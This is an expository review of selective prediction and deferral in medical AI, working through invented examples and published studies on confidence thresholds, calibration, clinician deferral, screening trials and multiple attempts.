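*Sensitivity* is the share of ill patients that a model identifies as ill, and *specificity* is the share of healthy patients that it identifies as healthy. In an invented example, a model estimates the probability that each of 1,000 patients has a disease and answers "yes" when the probability is above 0.5. Its confidence is the probability that its answer is correct. The patients fall into three groups, and the model's probabilities are exactly right.

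| Probability of disease | Patients | Ill | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 500 | 10 | no | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 20 | no | 0.95 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 60 | yes | 0.60 |

The model is right about 930 of 1,000 patients, or 93%, and finds 60 of the 90 who are ill. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, the system withholds its answers for the 100 patients the model labels ill. Accuracy on the other 900 is 96.7%, with 870 correct answers, but the system clears all of them, including 30 who are ill. Sensitivity among the answered cases therefore falls from 67% to zero.

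The confidence score is not at fault here. A rare disease seldom gets a high probability, so "yes" answers tend to be less confident than "no" answers, and a single threshold removes the "yes" answers first. The withheld group does include 60 of the 90 ill patients, who now go to a clinician. But the 96.7% accuracy on the remaining 900 patients doesn't show that the system detects the disease, because a program that always answered "no" would be equally accurate on them.

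### Intensive care: 25 conditions

Lechuga López and colleagues studied this problem with intensive-care data. Their models predict whether a patient has each of 25 conditions, such as acute kidney failure, from health records, a chest X-ray or both. The main model, MedFuse, processes the records and the X-ray with separate networks and combines the results. The researchers withheld the predictions with the highest entropy, which for a yes-or-no question are those with probabilities closest to 0.5.

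The study's AUROC measures how well the model separates patients with a condition from those without it, not right answers from wrong ones. To calculate *selective AUROC*, the researchers recomputed AUROC on the patients remaining at each threshold and took the area under the resulting curve.

| Model | AUROC | Selective AUROC | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0.681 | 0.625 | 1.42 |
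| X-rays only | 0.654 | 0.643 | 9.41 |
| MedFuse | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.08 |
| MedFuse with temperature scaling | 0.739 | 0.705 | 1.97 |
| MedFuse with loss-upweighting | 0.742 | 0.764 | 4.88 |

Withholding the uncertain cases therefore left MedFuse slightly worse, on average, at telling ill patients from healthy ones. The paper's introduction makes the stronger claim that combining the two kinds of data substantially degrades selective prediction. Its results don't support that, since MedFuse has a higher selective AUROC than either single-source model.

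A drop in selective AUROC also doesn't mean that selective accuracy fell. In the invented example, AUROC for the disease is 0.85 over all 1,000 patients. Withholding the third group removes the ill patients who were easiest to distinguish, so AUROC falls to 0.61 on the other 900, even though accuracy rises. Selective AUROC can fall as uncertain cases are withheld even when the model is perfectly calibrated, although Lechuga López and colleagues expect it to improve steadily. They observe that it collapses at strict thresholds, where nearly all the remaining patients belong to one class.

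They attribute the failures to miscalibration that the overall expected calibration error (ECE) does not show. MedFuse's average ECE is 2.08 points, but it is 49.2 points among patients who have the condition and 8.9 among those who don't. For one rare group of respiratory diseases, the ECE is 0.7 points overall, 92.1 among patients who have the condition and 5.5 among those who don't.

These class figures are less alarming than they look, because they group patients by true diagnosis, which nobody knows when the model makes its prediction. The invented model has an ECE of zero, yet 30 of its ill patients receive a "no" with a confidence of 0.95 or more. The same calculation gives it a class error of 59 points for ill patients and 6 points for healthy ones. A perfectly calibrated model can therefore produce the pattern that the paper describes as severe miscalibration. The class figures do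 show that the model is confident about many of the ill patients it misses, but recalibrating its probabilities would not necessarily change that.

Across the 25 conditions, MedFuse and two other models that combine records with X-rays tended to have worse selective performance where their error among ill patients was larger. Both problems could arise because some conditions are rare.

### What giving rare cases more weight does

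*Loss-upweighting* makes errors on patients with a rare condition count more during training. It raised MedFuse's selective AUROC from 0.705 to 0.764 but more than doubled its expected calibration error. Another training method, group-aware priors, reached a selective AUROC of 0.729. The reported spread around each selective AUROC is about 0.1, larger than either gain. Across all models and conditions, Lechuga López and colleagues describe the improvements from upweighting as small and rarely statistically significant.

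The invented example shows how upweighting can help. Giving ill patients five times the weight should ideally multiply the estimated odds of disease by five. The three groups' probabilities of disease become 0.09, 0.21 and 0.88. The answers stay the same, but the confidences become 0.91, 0.79 and 0.88, so the system now withholds the middle group first. The table compares the two models at 60% coverage, where the original model answers the first group and a random quarter of the middle group.

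| Model | Selective accuracy | Sensitivity | Selective AUROC at this coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.5% | 0% | 0.59 |
| Upweighted | 91.7% | 86% | 0.89 |

Upweighting restores the "yes" answers, but selective accuracy falls below the 93% that the model achieves without abstaining. A hospital that cares most about missed disease may prefer the second row, but it would have to choose the threshold by sensitivity because the first row has higher accuracy.

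### Endoscopy: mostly better at recognising normal images

In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) report sensitivity and specificity alongside selective accuracy. They trained five networks to separate normal images of the digestive tract from images of polyps, inflammation and other abnormalities, and averaged the networks' outputs. The 837 training and validation images all had the same resolution, while the 5,909 test images had other resolutions, as might happen when a hospital buys new equipment.

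| Measure | All images answered | Most confident 25% answered |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.3% | 85.2% |
| Specificity | 84.5% | 98.5% |
| Sensitivity | 46.1% | 61.1% |

Abstention captured 53% of the possible gain in accuracy at this coverage, a respectable share compared with those in earlier sections. But the model still missed 39% of the abnormal images it answered. Its accuracy and error rates imply that it made about 219 errors in the 1,477 answers it gave, and that about 204 of these errors were missed abnormalities.

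In a study by Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues, about 18% of the images that the system confidently called normal were abnormal. This is evidence against their conclusion that abstention reliably picks out confident normal cases. The system's confident "abnormal" answers were correct about 96% of the time, so a developer could set a separate threshold for each answer. Releasing only the confident "abnormal" answers would cover about 6% of the images, and the rest would need review.

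The model's uncertainty was highest for ulcerative colitis, whose milder grades are hard to see, and lower for polyps and severe inflammation of the oesophagus. Deferral therefore sends many subtle cases to experts, as it should, and the abnormal cases the model still answers are the more obvious ones. Its sensitivity of 61% on those cases is weak evidence of how it would do on subtle disease.

When training and test images came from a random split of the same collection, the model made no errors on its most confident 25%. Uncertainty became less informative when the resolution changed. The average entropy of wrong answers fell from 0.509 to 0.406, while that of right answers rose from 0.095 to 0.290. A threshold chosen on familiar images would therefore release more errors on unfamiliar ones and withhold more correct answers. The change in resolution may not be the only cause, because the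 random split also allowed a larger and more varied training set.

Temperature scaling on labelled images from the new setting reduced expected calibration error from 17.2 points to about 4, but it did not change how well the model separated abnormal from normal images. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues recommend choosing coverage to meet a minimum sensitivity on local cases, but they have not tested this in practice.

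A version of the method was also tested on 73 patients with growths in the larynx, and the most confident quarter of its answers were all correct. That quarter covers only about 18 patients, so the true error rate among such answers could be as high as 15%.

### How abstention can widen gaps between groups

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) showed that abstention can raise average accuracy while widening the accuracy gap between groups. Abstention can even lower accuracy for the group on which the model is already worst.

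For a yes-or-no question, we can measure how far the model's output is from the point where its answer would switch. We count this distance as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. With a confidence threshold, the model withholds answers whose distance is close to zero, whether they are right or wrong. Abstention helps on a group of questions whose distances centre on a positive value, because most of the confident answers are right. If the distances centre on a negative value, confident answers are wrong more often than hesitant ones, so abstaining lowers accuracy on the questions the model still answers.

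For the next table, we assume that the distances in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the system withholds every answer within 1 of the switching point.

| | Larger group (900 patients) | Smaller group (100 patients) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without abstention | 90% | 40% | 85% |
| Coverage | 62% | 33% | 59% |
| Selective accuracy | 98% | 32% | 94% |

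Overall accuracy rises by nine points, but the system answers fewer of the smaller group's cases and is less accurate on those it does answer. A model can do worse than chance on a group if it has learned a shortcut. For example, it might learn to recognise a collapsed lung by the drain doctors use to treat it, and then confidently clear patients who have not yet been treated.

Patients with a disease are such a group, and sensitivity is the model's accuracy on them. In the endoscopy study, sensitivity was 46% before abstention, so under the bell-curve model abstention should have lowered it. Instead it rose to 61%, and the accuracy gap between normal and abnormal images barely changed, from 38 points to 37. There were evidently fewer confident errors than the bell curve implies. Low accuracy in a group is therefore a warning that abstention may not help, but only results for that group can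 show whether it does.

Results by demographic group are not always available. Fazla and colleagues could not check whether confidence was equally reliable across groups because their medical-image benchmark does not record patients' age, sex or ethnicity.

### When the correct option is missing

A person who lists possible diagnoses may leave out the right one. To test whether confidence scores would detect this, Fazla and colleagues altered their multiple-choice questions in two ways. One version added the option "None of the options is correct" and kept the right answer. The other replaced the right answer with that option, which then became the correct choice.

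Adding the option lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 6.8 points across the 12 models, while replacing the right answer lowered it by 12.3 to 32.7 points. The table gives results for the replacement. Its score is the probability of the chosen option's token, which had been the best score for most models. Uncertainty is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, right answer replaced | Change in average uncertainty | AUROC of confidence, original | AUROC, right answer replaced |
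|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.0% | 31.4% | +2.4 | 0.720 | 0.601 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 43.0% | 30.7% | +0.6 | 0.642 | 0.547 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.2% | 9.5% | −1.9 | 0.636 | 0.484 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 39.0% | 13.0% | −0.8 | 0.670 | 0.505 |
| MedGemma-4B | 37.2% | 6.4% | +2.1 | 0.578 | 0.406 |

Uncertainty barely changed, so a threshold set on ordinary questions would still release about as many answers. The base model also has far fewer correct answers to release, so the hindsight ceiling for Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 50% coverage drops from 84% to 19%. The ranking also gets worse, and is at or below chance for the last three models in the table. A statistical certificate would offer no protection, because it assumes that future questions resemble the labelled ones.

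Measuring uncertainty by agreement among repeated answers worked better for one model. On Qwen2.5-VL-72B, uncertainty rose by 11.3 points when the right answer was missing, and the measure's AUROC rose slightly, from 0.657 to 0.677. On GPT-4.1-Mini, uncertainty rose by only 0.4 points. A developer would have to check each model for this rise.

### Uncertainty as a sign of fragile answers

Uncertainty did not respond to the missing option, but uncertainty on the original question did help predict which correct answers would become wrong after the change. Fazla and colleagues tested this by taking the questions each model had originally answered correctly and checking whether higher uncertainty went with a switch to a wrong answer. The table gives the resulting AUROCs.

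| Model | Option added | Right answer replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.71–0.80 | 0.58–0.65 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 0.67–0.77 | 0.53–0.63 |

The ranges cover the eight uncertainty scores. The paper's abstract says that uncertainty "reliably anticipates" these failures, but its analysis says the signal is not yet strong or consistent enough to predict individual switches. When the right answer was replaced, 12 of the 96 combinations of model and score did about as well as a trivial baseline or worse.

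The finding also has limited use as a warning that a question is defective. If the right diagnosis is missing from a real list, the hospital has only the defective question, and no original on which to measure uncertainty. On sound questions, it could use the finding to withhold answers that are likely to change when the options are presented differently. Fazla and colleagues suggest strengthening the signal by recalibrating or combining scores, but leave both to future work.

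### Video questions with fewer frames

Evidence can also be missing from the input. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first with 15 to 18 frames from each video and then with six. The model stated its confidence with each answer, and the system released only answers with a confidence of at least 0.71.

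| Measure | 15–18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Median stated confidence | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Error rate with no threshold | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Coverage at the threshold | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Error rate at the threshold | 9.4% | 9.3% |

Many questions need only a few frames, and removing two thirds of the frames lowered accuracy by only about four points. Average confidence fell by about three points, roughly as a calibrated score should. The small drop in confidence therefore does not establish Ortiz's conclusion that the model's confidence fails to reflect missing evidence. The threshold also kept the error rate the same by deferring ten more questions in every hundred. In Ortiz's example, a question about two dogs, the model answered correctly with a confidence of 1.00 and then, with fewer frames, wrongly at 0.70. The study's threshold of 0.71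 would have withheld that wrong answer.

The stable average hides differences between types of question. For questions about causes and the order of events, the system answered less often but was more accurate when it did. For questions that describe a scene, coverage stayed at 81% while the error rate rose from 7.4% to 13.6%, or from 6 to 11 errors among 81 answers. That difference is too small to rule out chance, but the pattern would worry a user because the threshold no longer compensates for the lost evidence.

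Token probabilities changed even less than stated confidence when the model saw fewer frames. In a separate run where the model gave only a letter, its average probability for the chosen option went from 0.870 with the full set of frames to 0.876 with six. When Ortiz took all six frames from the first half of each video, accuracy in that run fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability fell by only about one percentage point.

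Ortiz proposes limiting a model's confidence to what the available evidence can support, and training it to report lower confidence when frames are missing, but tests neither idea. Ortiz also recommends monitoring the input directly, for example by counting frames, so a system can detect missing evidence even when the model's confidence stays high.

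## What happens when clinicians take the deferred cases?

Selective accuracy leaves out the deferred cases, but each of those patients still needs a diagnosis. If the system's answers stand for the share c of cases it accepts and clinicians decide the rest, the accuracy of the whole arrangement is

joint accuracy = c × selective accuracy + (1 − c) × clinicians' accuracy on the deferred cases

Cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too, so clinicians may be less accurate on deferred cases than they are overall. Suppose a system answers 60% of cases with 95% accuracy and defers the rest to clinicians, who are right 90% of the time when they read every case. If they are right on only 80% of the deferred cases, joint accuracy is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.80, or 89%, one point below the clinicians alone. Joint accuracy would be 93% if they were right on 90% of the deferred cases.

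Clinicians working alone make 100 errors on 1,000 patients. Eighty of those errors fall among the 400 cases the system defers, so clinicians make only 20 on the 600 it accepts, an accuracy of about 97%. The system therefore handles the cases on which clinicians need the least help, and it makes 30 errors on them.

Subtracting the clinicians' overall accuracy from the joint accuracy gives the condition for a gain:

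gain over clinicians alone = c × (selective accuracy − clinicians' accuracy on the accepted cases)

The arrangement therefore beats clinicians alone only if the system is more accurate than they are on the cases it accepts. A statistical guarantee on the accepted answers doesn't establish this. The system in the example could have a valid guarantee for a 5% error tolerance and still add ten errors per thousand patients. By the same reasoning, the arrangement beats the model alone only if clinicians are more accurate than the model on the deferred cases.

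The calculation assumes that clinicians do as well on the deferred cases as they would if they read everything. With 60% fewer cases, they might take more care, and in the example they would break even with 82.5% accuracy on the deferred cases. They might also do worse if the deferral affects their judgement.

### Sending clinicians the cases they do better on

A confidence threshold selects cases for deferral only by how likely the model is to be right. Suppose the model and the clinicians are each right on half of a group of blurred scans, while on another group the model is right 80% of the time and clinicians 95%. If clinicians have time for only one group, a threshold would send them the blurred scans, which wouldn't improve accuracy. Sending them the other group would raise accuracy on it by 15 percentage points. The best way to rank cases for deferral is by how much more likely clinicians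 are to be right than the model. Estimating this requires records of clinicians' decisions.

*Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) trains an algorithm to either choose an antibiotic or defer to the doctor. When the algorithm defers, it receives the reward that the doctor's own choice would have earned, plus a small bonus. It therefore learns to defer where doctors usually choose well and to decide where they tend to make mistakes.

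The paper compares the doctors and the algorithm on the same accepted cases, as the condition for a gain requires. When the algorithm deferred 45% of cases, its rate of inappropriate treatment on the rest was 2.0% lower than the doctors'. When it deferred 85%, the difference grew to 3.1%. If these are percentage points, the benefit averaged over all patients still shrank from about 1.1 points to 0.5, because the algorithm decided only 15% of cases instead of 55%.

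Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues applied the same idea to existing diagnostic programs in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2022). Their system, CoDoC, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged and uses only the score the AI gives each scan. CoDoC uses past scans with known outcomes and recorded clinical decisions to estimate the scores at which clinicians do better than the AI.

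If λ is the weight on sensitivity and 1 − λ the weight on specificity, CoDoC defers a scan that the AI would call suspicious when

(1 − λ) × Pr(score, clinician says no | healthy) > λ × Pr(score, clinician says no | ill)

The left side is the number of false alarms that clinicians would correct, and the right side is the number of real cases they would wrongly dismiss. For a scan that the AI would call normal, the rule compares the real cases that clinicians would catch with the false alarms they would add.

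An earlier approach to mammography searched for two score thresholds and deferred every case that scored between them. Dvijotham and colleagues point out that with few cancers in the data, many pairs of thresholds perform equally well on past scans, and there is no way to tell from those scans which pair will work on new ones. CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores, which leaves a single best range to defer.

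CoDoC was tested on the records of 25,856 women in the UK screening programme, 414 of whom had confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. In that programme, two radiologists normally read each scan, and arbitration may bring in a third opinion.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First radiologist alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two radiologists with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
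| CoDoC, deferring to one radiologist | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC, deferring to two (tuned for sensitivity) | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, deferring to two (tuned for specificity) | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The method in the last row beats both the AI alone and the usual double reading, and it cuts radiologists' reading by 66%. The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives than with double reading, but the specificities in the table imply a reduction of about 21%.

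The version that defers to one radiologist needs only 0.15 human reads per scan. Its specificity is higher than that of double reading, but its sensitivity is 3.2 points lower, so it misses about 13 more of the 414 cancers. Dvijotham and colleagues call its accuracy superior to double reading, which is true only of specificity.

CoDoC cut false positives by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial programs that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis. For the other two, no way of deferring could have produced a significant improvement. Deferral works only if the AI's confidence score indicates where clinicians and the AI differ in accuracy.

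All of these results come from past records. The clinicians read the scans during their normal work, with no notice that a system had deferred a case to them. The calculation assumes that such a notice would not have changed their decisions.

### How clinicians respond when the AI abstains

In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states, mostly senior hospital doctors, with the rest mainly physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Each clinician read nine written cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were contributing, then chose treatments.

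Every clinician did the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned each clinician to one of two displays. One group saw the AI's predictions for all three conditions. The other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that the researchers had identified as mostly wrong. The researchers first gave this group a short quiz to check that they understood the message to mean neither yes nor no.

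The AI was right on 75% of its 135 predictions, three for each of 45 patients. The researchers hand-picked 28 predictions to hide, with an average accuracy of 10%, and showed the other 107, which were 91% accurate. The hindsight ceiling at 79% coverage is about 95%, so their selection achieved roughly four fifths of the possible gain in accuracy. Few of the estimators in earlier sections did as well. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a nearly ideal selector.

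The table covers only the 28 predictions that the system could hide. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals. Missed diagnoses and treatments are given as shares of the patients who had the condition, and unneeded diagnoses and treatments as shares of those who did not.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 66% (56–75) | 56% (46–66) | 64% (54–73) |
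| Missed diagnoses | 39% (30–48) | 44% (35–54) | 46% (37–56) |
| Unneeded diagnoses | 27% (14–45) | 43% (26–62) | 21% (10–37) |
| Treatment accuracy | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Missed treatments | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |
| Unneeded treatments | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |

In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, wrong advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by ten points, and withholding it recovered eight of them. An appendix to the paper gives slightly lower accuracies of 63% without AI, 53% with wrong advice and 62% with the advice withheld. The study found no significant difference between withholding the advice and using no AI, but it was designed to detect a drop of ten points, so it could easily have missed a drop of three or four points.

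Treatment recovered less well. Withholding the advice won back only five of the twelve points lost, and treatment decides what happens to the patient.

The kinds of errors also changed. Clinicians who saw the deferral message missed 46% of diagnoses, compared with 39% without AI, and 42% of needed treatments, compared with 31%. Only the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant. Fewer false alarms partly offset the extra missed diagnoses, perhaps because clinicians had become more reluctant to make a diagnosis. The rate of unneeded treatment stayed at about 40%, so nothing offset the extra missed treatments.

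Jabbour and colleagues suggest that, despite the quiz, clinicians may have taken the lack of an AI prediction to mean that the condition was absent. Conditions with a visible prediction may also have come to mind more easily. Or the message may have made the case seem harder and led clinicians to reason more slowly, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. The average difficulty rating rose, but only from 1.17 to 1.27 on a four-point scale.

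The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness, or anything else that changed over the survey, could also account for part of the increase. The researchers did randomise the comparison between the two displays, and there the miss rates were nearly the same, at 44% and 46% for diagnoses and 41% and 42% for treatments. The study is good evidence that hiding wrong predictions helps compared with showing them, but weaker evidence that the deferral message itself causes missed diagnoses.

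On the 107 predictions that both groups saw, clinicians were right 80% of the time without AI and 86% with it. Weighting the two sets of predictions by size gives a rough overall diagnostic accuracy for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Overall diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clinicians without AI | 77% |
| Clinicians who see every prediction | 80% |
| Clinicians who see only the reliable predictions | 81% |
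| AI decides the accepted cases, clinicians the rest | 85% |

The last row was calculated with the joint-accuracy formula, and nobody tested it. It is the highest because the AI was right on 91% of the accepted predictions, while clinicians who saw those predictions were right on only 86%. The clinicians must therefore have overruled some correct advice. When clinicians make the final decision, the first term of the formula has to use their accuracy with the AI's help instead of the AI's own accuracy.

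When the model's output was withheld, physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who have less training than physicians, recovered 15 points of diagnostic accuracy. Physicians recovered four, but the study was too small to test that difference. The study was also an online survey, without the pressure of a real ward, and proper training with the tool might reduce missed diagnoses.

### Screening trials: sorting scans is not the same as abstaining

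Several screening designs let the AI decide the clear cases alone. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes a simulation on past mammograms in which the AI cleared the scans it scored as normal, recalled the women whose scans it scored as suspicious, and left the rest to radiologists. The radiologists' workload fell by 62.6% and false positives by 25.1%, while sensitivity was no worse than with radiologists alone. A similar design for Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, sends only indeterminate samples to a pathologist. *Artificial intelligence for early detection of renal cancer in computed tomography* cites an estimate that this design would reduce pathologists' work by 57% without loss of accuracy.

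The randomised evidence concerns a different arrangement, in which the AI sorted scans but never withheld its answer or decided a case alone. The Swedish MASAI trial compared AI-supported mammography screening with ordinary double reading in 80,033 women. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read each scan the AI scored as low or intermediate risk and two read each high-risk scan, with the AI's findings to support them.

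The results below are from *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review of such studies.

| Measure | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.1 (5.4–6.9) | 5.1 (4.4–5.8) |
| Women recalled for further tests | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 28.3% | 24.8% |

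Reading workload fell by 44.3%. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that the AI sent about 90% of scans to a single reader. With the rest going to two readers, that averages about 1.1 reads per scan instead of two, so almost all of the saving came from dropping the second reader.

The increase in cancers found was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). This arrangement is safe only if one radiologist with the AI's advice does as well as two without it on the lower-risk scans, and the trial supports that. It doesn't show that the AI could have cleared those scans alone, because a radiologist looked at every one.

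Two large screening programmes detected more cancers with AI. In the German PRAIM study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, while recalls were almost unchanged at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. In Denmark's national programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI-assisted double reading, while recalls fell by about 20% and reading workload by a third. Neither was a randomised trial, so differences between the women or the radiologists may explain part of the change.

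Other studies use the AI as an additional reader of every scan. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, one radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250. The radiologists couldn't see the AI's results, and any scan the AI scored above a set risk went to a consensus meeting, even if no radiologist had flagged it. The UK study in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* kept both human readers. When they decided against a recall and the AI disagreed, two or three senior readers reviewed the scan.

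Such arrangements can find more cancers, but each disagreement creates work for the most experienced staff. Roy, Sossavi and Molière conclude from a meta-analysis in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* that sorting scans by risk consistently halves radiologists' workload without reducing detection. They warn that replacing the second reader with an AI may only move the work to arbitration. They recommend reporting sensitivity, recall and the net number of human reads together.

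### GPT-4o and medicines that patients could stop taking

In *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults* (2025), Socrates, Wright and colleagues tested deferral with a language model. They gave GPT-4o the records of 92 emergency patients aged 65 or over, who were taking 626 oral medicines in total. For each medicine, the model first checked whether any published criterion for stopping it might be relevant, then decided whether that criterion applied to the patient. Two medical students did the same task, and emergency physicians settled the disagreements between the students and the model.

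The study measured performance by the *F₁ score*, which ignores the medicines that everyone agrees to leave alone:

F₁ = 2 × right recommendations / (2 × right recommendations + wrong ones + missed ones)

Without abstention, GPT-4o scored 0.86 on the first step and 0.58 on the second, where only 47% of its recommendations to stop a medicine were right. Socrates and colleagues then had it defer its least confident decisions. They measured confidence either as a percentage the model stated or as the agreement among five sampled answers, weighted by each answer's stated confidence. The table gives the range of F₁ as the share of deferred cases varied.

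| Step | Stated confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Finding relevant criteria | 0.860–0.863 | 0.85–0.88 |
| Recommending that a medicine be stopped | 0.58–0.69 | 0.62–0.73 |

Abstention hardly affected the first step. On the second, F₁ with the agreement score rose roughly linearly as the model deferred more cases. Even at an F₁ of 0.73, there were about three wrong or missed recommendations for every four correct ones. If 0.62 is the F₁ at full coverage, part of the improvement over 0.58 came from the vote among five answers, which changes the base model, rather than from abstention.

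Socrates and colleagues call the gain marginal and attribute this to poor calibration, since the model's confidence in its recommendations never fell below 54.5%. But the confidence scores must have ranked the errors badly or given too many cases similar values, because overconfidence alone can leave the ranking unchanged and so cannot explain the small gain.

The study graded only the answers that GPT-4o kept, so it gives only the first term of the joint-accuracy formula. The second term would depend on who reviews the deferred cases. On a trial set of 75 medicines, the two students agreed only weakly about which to stop, with a kappa of 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The physicians reached 0.745. Passing uncertain cases to the students might have added little accuracy.

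### Review capacity and a harder mix of cases

A system that answers 60% of cases may save less than 60% of the work. If each deferred case takes one and a half times as long as the average case, the remaining 40% of cases take 60% of the original time, so the saving is 40%. Clinicians may also lose the easy cases that gave them a rest between hard ones. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, argue that deferral reduces fatigue because people can concentrate on a small set of uncertain cases. Their pilot compares accuracy with and without guidance, so it doesn't show whether a day of only uncertain cases is less tiring than a longer day of mixed ones.

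Deferral can also change how common a disease is among the patients a clinician sees. In the invented rare-disease example of the previous section, 9% of all patients were ill, but 60% of the deferred ones were. A clinician who is used to the ordinary rate may be too slow to suspect disease in the deferred group. This could lead to missed treatments like those in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, though those may have had a different cause.

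Review capacity also limits how high the threshold can be. If a system defers 400 cases a day and clinicians can review 300, the backlog grows by 100 a day unless the hospital lowers the threshold and accepts more errors. A threshold that suits the available staff at first may later defer too many cases. In Ortiz's test with fewer video frames, the same threshold would have given reviewers over a quarter more work, and a hospital that monitored only the error rate among accepted answers would not have noticed the increase.

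Some deferred cases can't be decided without more information. Missing information and other ambiguities in the record accounted for 39% of GPT-4o's errors in the deprescribing study. If a blood test is missing from the record, a reviewer with the same record won't have it either. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) therefore separates asking for missing information from handing the case to a clinician. Its experiments use synthetic patients, and it doesn't count any deferral as correct because there is no clinically validated standard for when to defer.

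A model can also be more accurate than a clinician early in a case and less accurate later. *DoC* (2026) describes a language model that follows an emergency conversation and decides at each point whether to commit to a diagnosis or wait. On 60 test conversations, the model was right in 70% of cases after hearing 30% of the dialogue, compared with 62% for a clinician trained in emergency care. After the full dialogue, the clinician was right in 90% and the model in 80%. The comparison included only one clinician, and the gaps amount to five or six conversations, but the results suggest that the gain from deferring to a clinician can depend on when the case is handed over.

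Reviewers might work faster if the system passed on its reasoning with each deferred case. Strong and colleagues built a language model that reads spinal scan reports and, when it defers, gives arguments for and against a disorder. In their pilot, 20 researchers without specialist training in spinal disorders judged the 30 reports on which the model was least certain. They saw its guidance only after giving their own answer, and only if they disagreed with the model. This order keeps the model from influencing the first judgement. Showing the guidance first would be quicker, but reviewers would then see the model's opinion before judging the cases where it is least reliable. In the respiratory-failure experiment, seeing such predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by ten points.

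## What can raise reliability past the ceiling?

The hindsight ceiling of p/c depends on one condition, that the base model's answers stay fixed. A system can pass it only by producing correct answers that the base model did not give. It can choose among several attempts, hand hard cases to a stronger model or obtain more information about the case. If such a change corrects a share u of all cases and spoils a share v that were right before, base accuracy becomes

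p′ = p + u − v

and p′ replaces p in the ceiling. For example, a change that corrects 15% of cases and spoils 5% raises a base accuracy of 60% to 70%. The highest possible coverage at a 90% target then rises from 67% to 78%.

### Several attempts at each question

A language model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. *Pass@k* is the share of questions that the model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. A selector that always picked a correct answer when there was one would reach this accuracy, so pass@k replaces p in the ceiling.

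If each independent attempt at a case has a chance s of being right, at least one of k attempts is right with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. Putting a model's average accuracy into this formula gives too high a figure when some cases are harder than others. Suppose s is 0.9 for half the cases and 0.3 for the other half, an average of 0.6. Using the average, the formula gives 99% for five attempts, but the true figure is 92%, because all five attempts fail on about 17% of the hard cases.

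The gain is still large for recent models. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, allowing five attempts instead of one raised the success rate by 13.0 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. Pass@k is much less informative on multiple-choice questions, because ten random guesses among four options include the right answer 94% of the time, with nothing to show which guess is right.

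### A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers

Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also a fifth of the wrong ones. The system keeps sampling until the checker accepts an answer, and abstains if it runs out of attempts. An accepted answer is then right with probability

s / [s + 0.2(1 − s)]

This doesn't depend on the number of attempts, because each attempt is independent and has the same odds. In the example above, accepted answers are right 98% of the time on the easy half and 68% on the hard half. In the last column below, a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses four.

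| Attempts allowed | Pass@k | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Points per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 68% | 88% | 28 |
| 2 | 75% | 84% | 86% | 24 |
| 5 | 92% | 97% | 83% | 17 |
| unlimited | 100% | 100% | 83% | 15 |

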